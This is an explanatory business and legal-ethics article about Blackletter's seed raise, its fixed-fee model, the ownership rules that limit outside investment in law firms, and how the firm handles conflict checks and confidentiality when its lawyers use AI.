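# Blackletter's $6 million raise and how a law firm built on its own AI works

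## What Blackletter announced and who is behind it

Blackletter is a law firm in Toronto and New York that sells legal work at fixed prices and builds the AI software its lawyers use. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it had raised $6 million USD ($8.5 million CAD) in a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares, or rights to shares, to outside investors. Lerer Hippeau, a New York venture capital firm, led the round. It has backed more than 350 companies since 2010, according to startups.gallery's *Lerer Hippeau*. Four other funds also invested: Seven Stars, Maple VC, Garage Capital and Ripple Ventures.

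The fullest account of the raise is Riehl's (2026) *Why an ex-Cohere leader doesn't want you to call…*, a short report for the Canadian technology news site BetaKit that draws on a phone call with the chief executive. *Blackletter Raises $6 Million in Seed Funding Led by Lerer Hippeau*, a funding digest from Bipsiq (2026), lists the same investors but dates the announcement a day earlier. Blackletter plans to spend the money on hiring lawyers and engineers and developing BlackletterOS, the system it uses to run its legal work.

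Five individuals also invested. Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere, the AI company where two of Blackletter's founders used to work. Sara Hooker previously ran Cohere's research arm and is now chief executive of the AI startup Adaption. Jae Lee is chief executive of TwelveLabs, which makes AI that analyses video. The four with ties to Cohere knew more than most investors about how those two founders work, but they are also the most likely to back a former colleague out of goodwill. Lerer Hippeau's decision to lead the round is probably a more independent sign of confidence.

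Six million dollars is an ordinary sum for a new law firm of this kind. Moritz, a San Francisco firm, raised $9 million in its seed round, according to The Global Legal Post's *AI-native law firm start-up Moritz secures $9m in seed funding round*. Falcon, in the Belgian city of Ghent, raised €1.5 million in October 2026. If each employee costs $250,000 a year (an assumed figure), a team of eleven costs $2.75 million a year, and $6 million would cover that team for a little over two years without any client fees. Faster hiring would shorten that period.

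### The founders and the team

Jonathan Rosenbluth, the chief executive, has a law degree from Harvard but made his career in technology and consulting. According to a speaker biography from the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, he joined Cohere in its early days, set up its sales, partnerships and business operations teams, and later led product strategy. Before that he was a consultant at McKinsey. The Org's *Jonathan Rosenbluth*, a directory profile, lists him at Cohere from April 2021 to August 2025. The only law firm job in the profile is a summer post at Skadden, a large New York firm. It also lists him as a co-founder of a company called Oumi from July 2025, which neither account of the raise mentions. Directory entries like this are often wrong or out of date, but an investor would want to ask about Oumi.

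David Stewart also came from Cohere. Riehl describes him and Rosenbluth as former "product and engineering leaders". Rosenbluth's background is in product and sales, so Stewart presumably brings the engineering experience. The third founder, Avi Brudner, was chief operating officer of Blue J and has the same job at Blackletter.

Cohere, a Toronto company, builds language models and sells them to businesses and governments. In September 2026 it agreed to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Blue J, also in Toronto, sells AI software for tax research. It raised $122 million USD in August 2025 after more than doubling its revenue (BetaKit, *Blue J raises $167.4-million CAD Series D after AI tax research platform*). Brudner therefore comes from a company that had already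 persuaded cautious professionals to pay for AI, and Blackletter has a similar problem with its own clients.

Rosenbluth traces the firm's origins to his time as a buyer of legal services at Cohere. He told Riehl it was "abundantly clear" there that AI should be improving legal work, but as a client he did not feel the improvement.

The firm worked in stealth, meaning without publicity, until June 2026. It offers corporate, commercial, financing, merger and acquisition, and employment work, mostly to startups, growing companies and their investors. In a sales listing for members of Visible Hands, a startup investor, corporate work includes forming a company and granting staff options to buy shares. Commercial work covers sales contracts, supplier contracts and confidentiality agreements, and employment work ranges from offer letters to handbooks. Financing work is the paperwork for taking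 in investors' money. Much of this work recurs in similar form, which makes it attractive to automate. Mergers are larger and less regular. They appear in the November coverage but not in that listing or the firm's job advertisements, so they may be a newer or smaller line of business.

Blackletter is still tiny, with 11 employees according to Built In's *Blackletter*, a profile on a recruitment site. If that number includes the three founders and the head of sales named as a contact in the Visible Hands listing, at most seven people are left to do the legal work and programming. In its advertisement for a *Commercial Counsel (Canada)*, a Toronto post for a lawyer with four to ten years' experience, the firm tells applicants they would be among its "first legal hires".

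Blackletter began hiring before it announced the raise. Built In's *Jobs at Blackletter* lists three remote jobs for American lawyers, in venture financing, commercial contracts and employment. Blackletter posted the financing ad, *Venture Financing Counsel*, no later than September 2026, and it describes the firm as "backed by leading venture investors". Blackletter therefore probably had at least part of the $6 million by then, and some of the growth the money was meant to pay for may already have happened.

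### Hourly bills and fixed fees

Blackletter charges fixed fees. It agrees on a price with the client before the work starts, and that price holds however long the work takes. Most business law firms charge by the billable hour instead, so the client pays for the time lawyers work.

For most of American legal history, lawyers charged flat fees, often from price schedules that bar associations published (foggd, *Re-Engineering the Law Firm*). The timesheet goes back to Reginald Heber Smith, who took over the Boston Legal Aid Society around 1913–14 and borrowed from studies of factory efficiency to handle more cases on a small budget. Lawyers used timesheets internally for decades before basing bills on them. Today the billable hour accounts for about 90% of legal spending, according to Manifest OS, a company that supports fixed-fee law firms (cited in Chowdhry, 2026, *Manifest OS*). That figure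 is best treated as rough, because the company has an interest in making the old model look both dominant and due for replacement.

An invented example shows what is at stake when software speeds up legal work. A company wants a lawyer to review a supply contract, which normally takes ten hours. One firm charges $500 an hour, and another quotes a fixed $4,000. An hour of the lawyer's time costs either firm $200 in salary and overheads.

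| Time the review takes | Hourly firm: client pays | Hourly firm: left after costs | Fixed-fee firm: client pays | Fixed-fee firm: left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours (normal) | $5,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 hours (with good software) | $2,000 | $1,200 | $4,000 | $3,200 |
| 14 hours (the job goes badly) | $7,000 | $4,200 | $4,000 | $1,200 |

When the review drops from ten hours to four, a firm that bills by the hour charges its client $3,000 less and keeps $1,800 less. A fixed-fee firm charges its client the same amount and keeps $1,200 more. If the job overruns, the client bears the extra cost under hourly billing, and the firm bears it under a fixed fee.

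A law firm that bills by the hour has little reason to work faster unless it has other work waiting. The International Bar Association's *The AI-native law firm* objects that hourly billing brings in more revenue the slower the work is, though a busy firm can sell the hours it saves to someone else, and a slow firm loses clients. Rosenbluth's case for starting a law firm instead of a software company rests on this weak incentive to save time. He told Riehl that lawyers elsewhere are "disincentivized" from using AI tools to the full, so Blackletter makes tools for lawyers it employs itself.

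In the table, the fixed-fee firm's client gets none of the savings from the faster software. Clients benefit only if the firm quotes a lower fee, usually because of competition. In the Visible Hands listing, Blackletter tells startups that its fees are "often under half the cost of legacy firms", but it gives no prices or comparisons, so readers can't check the claim.

According to the listing, a client sends in a task, gets a price at once and pays that price for the finished work. Riehl also calls the pricing "outcome-based", though taken literally that would mean a fee that depends on the result, such as whether a deal closes.

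### The "AI-native" label

Many new firms of this type call themselves AI-native. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* (2026) defines such a firm as one that has built AI into its service, pricing and workflow from the start, unlike an older firm that adds AI to its existing way of working. The term has some prestige. Mike Schmidtberger, who had chaired the executive committee of Sidley Austin, one of the largest American firms, left at the end of 2025 and became chairman of Norm Law, an AI-native firm then two months old. Falcon's founders want to build Europe's first AI-native law firm and "bury the billable hour", according to the press release in LawFuel's *Law Firm Startup Falcon Raises Money To 'Bury the Billable Hour'* (2026).

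Rosenbluth does not want Blackletter to be called "AI-native". He told Riehl that the firm is hiring great lawyers and that the term suggests "cheap and fast" to him. He added that people don't call a firm Microsoft-native because its lawyers use Microsoft Word.

This is a weak argument about what kind of firm Blackletter is. Every law firm can buy Word, and none bases its prices on it. Blackletter writes its own software and quotes prices that make sense only if the software saves time. It also expects its lawyers to improve the system as they work, and its advertisement for a commercial lawyer says that the recruit's expertise "educates our platform". By Bloomberg Law's definition, Blackletter is an AI-native firm. It also advertises low prices and speed. The Visible Hands listing offers document review in under 24 hours, along with the claim of half the cost.

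His objection is easier to defend as a commercial judgement. A founder choosing a lawyer for a financing round is worried about mistakes, and a name that puts the software first may add to that worry. Lex Generalis, a small American firm founded by venture capitalists, also does not describe itself as AI-native, although it uses AI tools to draft documents and builds some of its own, according to The Global Legal Post's *'A fancy deck and a round of funding doesn't make a law firm'*.

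The label "AI law firm" is a poor guide to what a client will pay. Lex Generalis charges about $400 to $700 an hour for much of its work and a fixed price for some. Covenant, one of the firms in Chambers' *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm*, charges a fixed fee for a review done mostly by its software, then bills by the hour for any work its lawyers do afterwards. A client learns more by asking which parts of a job the fixed price includes, and who pays if the other side's lawyers drag out the negotiation.

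### How much demand there is

The main evidence of demand for Blackletter's services is its client count, which the two accounts of the raise describe differently. Riehl, citing Rosenbluth, writes that the firm has "courted" 75 clients since June, which would ordinarily mean that it hopes to win them. Bipsiq writes in its digest that the firm "has secured more than 75". Bipsiq's version is more likely, since Riehl next names "some of its clients", but both counts appear to come from the firm, so the digest does not confirm Riehl's interview.

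If the higher claim is true, Blackletter gained 75 clients in about five months, or 15 a month, which is fast for a firm of eleven people. The total doesn't show how much work the firm has, because a startup that sent in one confidentiality agreement at a discount counts the same as a company that handed over all its contracts. The firm has so few lawyers that most of the 75 have probably bought small jobs. It tells job applicants that "early traction has been strong" but gives no numbers.

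Three of Blackletter's clients have been named. TwelveLabs is the least persuasive example because its chief executive, Lee, is an investor in Blackletter. He may well have invested because he liked the service, but he also gains if the firm does well, so his company is not a disinterested customer.

Ada, a Toronto company that makes AI for customer service, recently agreed to merge with the American company Dialpad in a deal that Riehl puts at $600 million CAD. Work on a deal that size would be strong evidence of what Blackletter can handle, but Rosenbluth would not comment on whether the firm had helped. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and often decline such questions, so his silence is no evidence either way. Ada's presence on the client list does not show that Blackletter has experience with large mergers.

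The third client is Fanatics, a large American sports company. Bipsiq names the specific unit, Fanatics Betting & Gaming. Nobody from Fanatics appears among the investors, and a company that large can afford any law firm, so it is the best sign of demand among the three clients. However, neither account covers what Blackletter did for it or whether it returned with more work.

The coverage and the firm's sales and recruitment material include no valuation, revenue figure or price list. The Visible Hands listing offers members 10% off list prices and includes the words "up to $7,000", which may be the most a member can save, but it doesn't give the prices. Blackletter also hasn't released the number of matters it has completed (a matter is one piece of work for a client, such as a contract review), the share of clients who return, or the error rates of its software and lawyers.

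Startups at this stage often keep such figures private, though some competitors have been more open. Alecto, an AI law firm for consumers that is moving into British house sales, reported $8 million in revenue when it raised $20 million the same month (Young, 2026, *AI law firm Alecto raises $20m as it targets UK conveyancing*). Manifest OS published its $750 million valuation. The missing error rate matters most to prospective clients, and a general counsel could reasonably ask for it before sending any work. An investor would start by asking about revenue and whether the $6 million went to the law firm itself or to a separate business that owns the software. Neither account of the raise covers that second, legal question.

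## Taking investors' money when only lawyers may own a law firm

Law firms in Ontario and New York generally can't sell shares to a venture fund, because both places allow almost no one but lawyers to own a law firm and forbid lawyers to split their fees with outsiders. The funds behind Blackletter's $6 million therefore hold either a stake in some company other than the law firm or an interest that fits a narrow exception. Which one they hold affects how much control they have and how much of a client's fee can reach them.

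### What the rules forbid

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that states adopt, often with changes. Model Rule 5.4 forbids lawyers to share legal fees with non-lawyers, form partnerships with them to practise law, or let them direct a lawyer's professional judgement, according to ABA Journal's *McDermott's private equity plan could test long-standing bans on outside funding*. New York's Rule 5.4 has the same core restrictions. A New York lawyer may not practise in a for-profit firm if an investment fund or any other non-lawyer owns even 1% of it. The only exception is a dead lawyer's estate, which may hold an interest for a limited time.

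New York also bars non-lawyers from serving as directors or officers of such a firm. This could matter for Blackletter, whose founders include a chief executive and a chief operating officer. Rosenbluth has a law degree, but the rule requires a licence to practise, and neither account of the raise reports whether he or his co-founders hold one. Any founder without a licence would need to hold their executive title in a separate company.

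The Law Society of Ontario regulates the province's lawyers and paralegals. Its rule 3.6-7 forbids lawyers to share fees, directly or indirectly, with anyone who lacks a Law Society licence, and lawyers who practise through a professional corporation can't sell its shares to outsiders. By-Law 7 lets lawyers take partners from other professions, such as accountants, if the partners' work supports the legal practice and the lawyers control the services those partners give to clients. This exception doesn't cover venture funds because they don't practise a profession.

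The Canadian rules exist to keep lawyers independent, avoid conflicts of interest and protect the public, according to *Management services and the evolution of private investment in Canadian law firms*, a commentary by the western Canadian law firm MLT Aikins. Fixed fees give a concrete reason to worry about independence, because the firm makes more money if it skips a second reading that the client would never see. A lawyer who owns the firm faces the same temptation, but unlike an investment fund, she can lose her licence for giving in to it.

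American rules allow some exceptions. Stephen Gillers, an ethics scholar at New York University, points out in the ABA Journal that Rule 5.4 already lets non-lawyer staff share a firm's profits through retirement plans. According to *Private Equity Investment in U.S. Law Firms* (2025), a survey by the large American firm Sidley, Washington, D.C. has allowed some non-lawyer partners since 1991, probably so that firms could bring in lobbyists and government officials with useful connections. But the D.C. exception covers only people who work in the firm, not passive investors.

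### Putting the software in a separate company

American investors usually get around the ownership ban with a management services organization, or MSO. Outsiders may own an MSO, which sells technology, staff and administration to a law firm owned by lawyers. The model comes from medicine, where investors who can't own a doctors' practice own the business that runs its offices. Atrium, a legal startup that closed in 2020, had a similar two-company structure.

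For a new firm with its own software, the arrangement would work roughly as follows. Investors buy shares in the MSO, which employs the engineers, pays for the AI models and owns the software. The lawyers own the law firm, which signs up clients and collects their fees. The firm pays the MSO for its services, and the lawyers keep what remains after salaries and other costs.

| | Law firm | MSO |
|---|---|---|
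| Owners | Lawyers only | Investors and founders, and sometimes lawyers |
| Employees | Lawyers, and usually the people who do legal work under them | Engineers and staff in sales, finance and recruiting |
| Property | Client files and engagement letters | Software, leases and equipment |
| Income | Legal fees from clients | Service fee from the law firm |

The law firm and the MSO sign a master services agreement, which lists the services the MSO supplies, such as IT, marketing and recruiting, and sets their price. An AI-based firm would also need a licence to use the software, with terms for what happens to the licence and the clients' data if the agreement ends. Those terms may matter more than who owns the firm. If the firm can't work without software it would lose by leaving, its lawyers have little bargaining power, even though they own the whole firm.

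Many large Canadian firms already keep their staff, leases and technology in a separate company, MLT Aikins writes, but the lawyers generally own that company too, so selling it to outsiders is new.

Blackletter plans to spend its money on lawyers as well as engineers, and an MSO makes that awkward. Engineers can work for the MSO, but lawyers who advise clients have to work for the law firm, which can't sell shares to the funds. The MSO could lend the firm money for salaries, or charge it very little in the early years. But if the MSO became the firm's main creditor through a large loan, its investors might have a good deal of power over a firm they can't own.

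### When a service fee becomes fee-sharing

MLT Aikins lists five questions that Canadian regulators would probably ask about an MSO. The first two, which concern its price, are whether the arrangement amounts to fee-sharing with non-lawyers and whether investors' returns follow legal fees or profits too closely.

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year in legal fees and pays its MSO $400,000. The contract could set that price as a flat sum or as 40% of fees. The payment would be the same under either contract in the first year, but would differ once the firm's fees changed.

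| Firm's legal fees | Flat price: MSO receives | Flat price: firm keeps | 40% of fees: MSO receives | 40% of fees: firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $1 million | $400,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| $2 million | $400,000 | $1.6 million | $800,000 | $1.2 million |

When fees double, the flat payment stays at $400,000 and the percentage payment rises to $800,000. An MSO paid a percentage receives 40 cents of every additional dollar clients pay, whether or not it does any more work, so its payment looks much like a share of legal fees.

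If fees halve, a flat price leaves the lawyers only $100,000 to pay themselves and everyone else at the firm. A firm that short of cash may accept clients it should turn away, or rush its work. A flat price is better evidence of a genuine service charge, but it doesn't guarantee that lawyers can use their judgement freely.

The Texas Commission on Professional Ethics concluded in Opinion 706 (2025) that lawyers may own shares in an MSO alongside outside investors. Lawyers must make sure that the MSO doesn't receive a portion of legal fees, and its owners may not influence the lawyers' professional judgement. California passed a law in October 2025 allowing MSOs that are paid a flat fee, according to Sidley. The law forbids payments for referrals and payments that rise with the amount a client recovers.

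An MSO and a law firm could still agree on a flat price and renegotiate it each year to match the firm's revenue. A regulator would then have to look at the pattern of payments as well as the contract. Software fees are easier to judge than management fees because other companies sell legal AI by subscription, and a regulator could compare the MSO's price with theirs.

These limits are a particular problem for venture funds. Sidley notes that investors in a law firm's MSO can earn only the recurring management fee, whereas investors in accounting firms can also earn a return from parts of the business that bring in revenue. A steady fee may suit a private equity firm, which often buys businesses with reliable income, but venture funds expect many of their startups to fail and need a few to grow enormously. An MSO might grow by charging for each lawyer who uses its software, though California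 might not accept that as a flat fee. It could also sell the software to other law firms, but Rosenbluth has chosen to build tools for Blackletter's own lawyers. If Blackletter uses an MSO, its investors' return therefore depends heavily on how large this one law firm becomes.

### Non-lawyer owners under an Arizona licence

Arizona abolished its version of Rule 5.4 in 2021. A law firm there can apply to the state's Supreme Court for a licence as an alternative business structure, or ABS, which non-lawyers may own in part or in full. Investors can hold shares in the law firm itself and take its profits without a second company or a service fee. Each ABS must have a compliance lawyer who is responsible for audits twice a year. Arizona had approved 136 of these firms by the end of April 2025. Non-lawyers wholly owned 59% of the firms that received licences in 2024 and whose ownership is known.

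Eudia, a legal AI company, used this route in autumn 2025 to open Eudia Counsel, which combines AI with outsourced legal services. KPMG, the accounting group, and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, also have law practices under ABS rules. Eric Dodson Greenberg, who writes enthusiastically about Eudia Counsel's model in Bloomberg Law, sits on Eudia's client advisory board. He expects AI companies to sell software to corporate clients first and add a law firm once those clients trust them. Blackletter instead started by selling legal services.

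An Arizona licence is of limited use elsewhere. An ABS can't open a branch in a state that keeps Rule 5.4. Sidley describes four ways in which these firms work outside Arizona anyway:

- They refer clients to local lawyers for a share of the fee.
- They ask a court to let one of their lawyers appear in a particular case.
- They rely on rules that let out-of-state lawyers do temporary work.
- They supply temporary lawyers, whom an independent lawyer supervises, to firms or clients in other states.

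Most of these would suit Blackletter poorly. Permission to appear in court does not help with a supply contract, and a firm with a New York office would struggle to describe its work there as temporary. Referral fees are also becoming harder to collect. California's 2025 law stops the state's lawyers from sharing fees with lawyers at an out-of-state ABS unless they meet certain criteria. Illinois has since outlawed such sharing, according to Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry*.

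Utah offered something similar through a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme that exempts chosen businesses from some rules. Its Supreme Court later closed the sandbox to firms that wanted only outside ownership. The number of participants fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 in April 2025, and many planned to move to Arizona.

### What is open in Ontario and New York

Neither Ontario nor New York has an alternative business structure (ABS) regime like Arizona's. Sidley lists Arizona, Utah, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico as places that have loosened the ownership rule, and Washington, Indiana and Minnesota as states that are reportedly considering sandboxes. New York is on neither list. MLT Aikins sees little sign that Canadian law societies will permit broad private equity ownership.

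That leaves the MSO. Lucian Pera, a Memphis lawyer who specialises in legal ethics, told the ABA Journal that a correctly structured MSO complies with Model Rule 5.4, and that no ethics rule needs to change to allow one. His reading is reasonable and probably the usual one among lawyers who arrange such deals. But Pera belongs to the Private Equity Legal Alliance, a group of consultancies, investors and law firms that promotes outside investment, and the Texas opinion that supports him doesn't bind New York.

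It is less certain whether Ontario would allow the structure. MLT Aikins writes that Canadian company law would almost certainly permit it, and that the difficulty is lawyers' professional duties. Its other three questions for regulators are about investors' influence over legal work, the protection of confidential information, and whether the lawyers are independent in practice. The nearest Canadian example it gives is Litco LSO, a company that runs back-office operations for law firms and sold a minority stake to the Canadian Business Growth Fund in 2025. The deal shows that investors are interested, but regulators have not yet decided whether such stakes count as indirect participation in legal fees.

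A firm with offices in Toronto and New York has to satisfy both sets of rules. One management services organization (MSO) can support several law firms, so a Toronto practice and a New York practice could share one. But a price for the MSO's services that is allowed in New York might still count as fee-sharing in Ontario.

### What Blackletter has disclosed

The coverage of the raise, Blackletter's job advertisements and its sales listing for Visible Hands members don't identify the company that issued the shares or the law firm's owners. A separate software company would be an ordinary choice for a firm in its position, but none of this material mentions one, so Blackletter's structure is unclear.

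Some legal businesses disclose this in their terms of service. Rocket Lawyer, an online legal company, tells customers that it is not a law firm and that some of its owners and managers are not lawyers. It warns that protections such as attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyer and client from disclosure, may therefore differ. It also names the subsidiary through which it offers legal services. Blackletter's clients should find the equivalent information in their engagement letters, which ought to name the entity they are hiring. They can also look up their lawyers in Ontario's and New York's public registers.

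The same question matters to job applicants. Blackletter's advertisements for a commercial lawyer in Toronto and for *Employment Counsel (US)*, a remote post for a lawyer licensed in any American jurisdiction, both offer "competitive salary plus equity". Neither names the entity in which the recruit would own equity.

Shares in a law firm usually pay out part of each year's profits, and only lawyers can buy them. Shares in a software company may pay nothing for years, then a great deal if someone buys the business. A higher service fee raises the software company's income and lowers the law firm's, so a lawyer with equity in an MSO would gain at her own firm's expense. The Texas commission allows lawyers to own such shares but tells them to consider possible conflicts. An applicant should ask which company is offering the equity, what it owns and who else holds its shares.

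### Acting opposite the firm's own backers

According to its Visible Hands listing, Blackletter's financing work includes SAFEs, which give an investor the right to shares at a later round, and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. It also includes priced rounds, in which investors buy shares at an agreed price. The other party to these deals is often a venture fund, and Lerer Hippeau, one of Blackletter's backers, has invested in hundreds of companies. A founder is likely to eventually ask Blackletter to negotiate against one of its own backers.

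Suppose such a fund offers to invest in a Blackletter client. The founder's lawyer should press for a higher share price and fewer veto rights for the fund. Every concession she wins makes the deal worse for an investor whose support Blackletter may need in its next round. That can make her push less hard, even if the fund never contacts her.

Under New York's Rule 1.7, a conflict exists if a reasonable lawyer would see a significant risk that her own financial, business or personal interests will harm her judgement for the client. In Ontario, there must be a substantial risk that the lawyer's own interest, or her duties to someone else, would materially and adversely affect her work for the client or her loyalty to the client. Neither test requires proof that the client has been harmed. In both places the lawyer can usually continue if she reasonably believes she can still represent the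 client properly and the client gives informed consent. New York requires written confirmation of that consent, and Ontario normally expects a written record.

A fund doesn't become a client merely by investing in the firm, so Blackletter wouldn't automatically be acting for both sides. But Bipsiq writes that Blackletter's clients include investors, without naming any. If one of those investors had also backed Blackletter and was the other party to a client's financing, the conflict would be much more serious, because a lawyer can't argue for both a higher and a lower price. Consent may not cure that conflict.

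TwelveLabs raises a related problem, because it is a Blackletter client and its chief executive has invested in the firm. Another client might want to license TwelveLabs' technology or sue the company. A routine search of the client list would find that connection, but it would miss a startup in which one of Blackletter's investors owns 15%, unless the firm also keeps an up-to-date record of its investors' holdings.

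Lawyers also may not disclose a client's confidential information to investors without the client's consent or some other legal ground. A fund would gain from knowing which startups are about to raise money and which have founders in dispute. Investors normally receive sales reports, which could reveal this if they listed clients by name and type of work. Blackletter's software retains details of clients and their earlier matters, so if an investor-owned company runs it, the lawyers also have to control what that company's staff can see.

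Established startup lawyers have a milder version of the same problem. They rely on venture funds to recommend them and then negotiate against those funds, and many clients accept this. Blackletter's tie is closer because the funds have invested in the business. The firm could manage most cases by disclosing the tie early and helping the founder find another lawyer for that round. Before signing an engagement letter, founders can protect themselves by asking whether anyone on the other side has invested in Blackletter or a related company.

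### The argument over outside money

The best argument for outside money in a firm like Blackletter is that software costs a lot before it earns anything. Traditional partnerships struggle to fund it because they distribute most of their profits each year, Greenberg argues in Bloomberg Law, so spending on technology reduces current partners' pay and mostly benefits later partners. Outside investors can wait longer for a return, and without them a firm of eleven people would probably have to buy its AI from someone else.

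Edward Adams and John Matheson of the University of Minnesota make a broader argument, that firms with non-lawyer owners would increase competition and serve people on low and middle incomes who can't afford a lawyer now, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (2026). Blackletter offers little support for that claim, since it sells to startups and their investors. Its lower prices might still help a small company that would otherwise sign a contract without advice.

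In *The hard truth about private equity's entry into the law firm market*, Murad (2026) responds to the fear that profit-seeking owners would hurt clients. Murad works in acquisitions and owns an Ontario law firm, so he has an interest in the answer. He argues that most lawyers already work for money and that many run their businesses badly. He gives the example of a lawyer who works for months without payment, sends a very large bill and withdraws when the client can't pay. He thinks managers working for investors would bill clearly because they need clients to come back.

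The example is fair, but a price agreed in advance solves that problem no matter who owns the firm. Murad's larger claim, that investors' returns depend on better service, is less convincing for law than for Uber, one of his comparisons. A passenger knows at once if the car is late, but a founder who receives a tidy contract within a day may not learn for three years that it lacks an important clause, and by then the investor may have sold its shares.

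Opponents fear that commercial interests will shape legal decisions. Daniel Cotter, a Chicago corporate lawyer, told the ABA Journal that many firms outsource their IT without harm because "the IT guys don't tell the lawyers how to run cases". That separation is less clear with an AI system that drafts contracts, since its engineers might decide, for instance, which clauses it flags for a lawyer and which it passes as routine. If investors own the engineers' employer, their wish to save lawyers' time could affect legal work without anyone giving a lawyer an order. This seems a more realistic danger for an AI-based firm than a fund manager dictating advice, and the firm's lawyers can reduce it by approving those settings themselves.

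Larger firms are also exploring ways to take investors' money. McDermott Will & Schulte, formed by a merger in August 2025, confirmed later that year that it was considering splitting into a lawyer-run firm and an MSO funded by private equity. Its chairman called the talks preliminary in November. Paul Weiss, Quinn Emanuel and Proskauer have also spoken to private equity investors, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw's Private Equity Moment* (2026). *Local Law Firm Lands Private Equity Backing* (Welk, 2026) reports that Wood Smith Henning & Berman, a national firm based in Santa Monica, has completed an MSO deal. Holland & Knight has expanded its practice in arranging these investments in response to strong demand, according to Law360 Pulse's *Holland & Knight Builds Up Team As MSO Deal Demand Rises*.

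In *Weil Gotshal is a canary in the legal coal mine*, Hausberg (2026) argues that a rethink of the taboo on outside capital is overdue because law firms' traditional business model is under strain. Several states disagree. The Illinois law attempts to restrict MSOs and fee-sharing with Arizona-style firms, which could make it harder for a firm to serve startups across the country. In October, Tennessee's Supreme Court kept its ban on non-lawyer ownership but left room to revisit the subject, according to Akers in *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms*.

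David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, thinks that investors' money will reach law firms whatever the ownership rules, and that states can choose only how well they supervise it. He told the ABA Journal that an ABS is subject to public oversight, while MSOs can be "opaque and hard to monitor". If he is right, a strict ownership ban may push investors towards MSOs, which are harder to regulate. Arizona's court examines each ABS before licensing it. A client in Toronto or New York whose law firm pays an investor-owned MSO has no comparable licence to check, and has to ask the firm who owns the MSO and how the MSO sets its fee.

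## How a matter moves from request to finished work

Suppose a large retailer wants to buy a startup's staff-scheduling software for $60,000 a year. The retailer sends its standard contract, which favours the retailer throughout, and the startup's head of sales wants it signed by the end of the month. Blackletter advertises this sort of service, and its Visible Hands listing describes the steps. The client submits the contract by Slack, email or an online portal and gets a fixed price immediately. An experienced lawyer leads the review with help from the firm's AI system, and the client receives the finished work and a plain summary within 24 hours.

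The listing offers this process for "everyday matters", meaning commercial, employment and corporate work. It doesn't include financing rounds, presumably because several parties negotiate them over weeks. Moritz, the San Francisco firm, works in nearly the same way. It takes requests by email, Slack or its own platform, quotes a fixed fee and returns work within the day, according to LawFuel's *Inside Moritz*. Moritz says its AI does roughly 80% of the work, while senior lawyers do the rest and give all the advice. That percentage is hard to interpret because the lawyers' 20% may involve most of the risk. Blackletter doesn't give a percentage for its own AI.

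### What is known about BlackletterOS

BlackletterOS manages the flow of legal work, automates multi-step tasks and stores information about clients and their earlier matters, according to Bipsiq. Lawyers remain responsible for legal judgement, advice and outcomes. In its advertisements for a commercial lawyer and an American employment lawyer, Blackletter says recruits will look for patterns across negotiations and turn them into better templates, clauses and playbooks. A playbook is a written set of preferred and fallback positions for negotiating a type of contract.

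These claims come from the firm itself, or from a digest that probably relies on its statements, and they don't show how well the system works. The rest is inference. Automating a multi-step task usually means using an agent, an AI system that works through the steps with tools and documents. For the retailer's contract, an agent might find the startup's playbook, compare each clause with it, mark up the document and draft the summary. The firm probably hadn't settled some of the process around the software when it advertised for recruits, since it asked them to help define its standards for client communication and managing matters.

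Blackletter hasn't disclosed which language models its system uses. Cohere's founders are investors, but that isn't evidence that Blackletter uses Cohere's models. Riehl calls the platform proprietary, but it could still be built around another company's model. The choice of model matters to clients because the model's supplier may process their contracts, and the supplier's terms determine whether it can keep them.

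AI contract review is now an ordinary product. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Microsoft began selling more than 20 legal skills inside its Copilot assistant in October 2026, including contract review, drafting and tracking obligations. Any advantage BlackletterOS has probably lies in what it stores about clients and how well it fits the lawyers' work.

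### Intake: conflicts and confidentiality

Before anyone at Blackletter reads the retailer's contract, the firm must check whether the retailer is also a client. A lawyer generally can't negotiate against her own client, even on an unrelated matter, unless both sides give informed consent. New York's Rule 1.10(e) requires a law firm to keep a written record of its engagements and check each new engagement against it. The rule covers new matters for existing clients, so checking only when the startup signs up isn't enough.

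Software can search the client list in seconds. It can also look up parent companies and subsidiaries, which matters because the buyer named in a contract is often a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. A lawyer then has to decide whether a match is a real conflict of interest and whether consent can resolve it. If the buyer were Fanatics, one of Blackletter's named clients, the firm would have to get both companies' consent or decline the job.

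Startups often buy software from each other, so doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples the possible conflicts. A firm with 75 clients has 2,775 pairs of companies that might one day sign a contract with each other, and a firm with 150 has 11,175, though most pairs never will.

An immediate quote is risky if it comes before the conflict check. The startup's head of sales might post the contract in Slack with a note that the startup will accept almost any terms to close this quarter. If the retailer is already a client, Blackletter now has damaging confidential information about the company its client is negotiating with, and it may have to withdraw from both sides. A portal can prevent this by requiring the parties' names before it accepts a document, which is harder to enforce in an open Slack channel. A missed conflict usually comes to light late, when the firm withdraws mid-negotiation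 or the other side's lawyer objects.

The head of sales may also lack authority to accept legal risk for the startup. Blackletter's client is the startup, so the lawyer needs to know who at the company can approve a concession. Software can store that person's name, but someone at the firm has to ask for it and notice when the approver changes.

Confidentiality duties also begin at intake. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies its model rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand how a tool uses the information they enter. They need the client's informed consent before using a tool that learns from that information and might reveal it later, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2024-5 requires consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a system that will share it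 with others. In Ontario, rule 3.3-1 requires lawyers to hold client information in strict confidence, and the Law Society's 2024 white paper applies that duty to generative AI.

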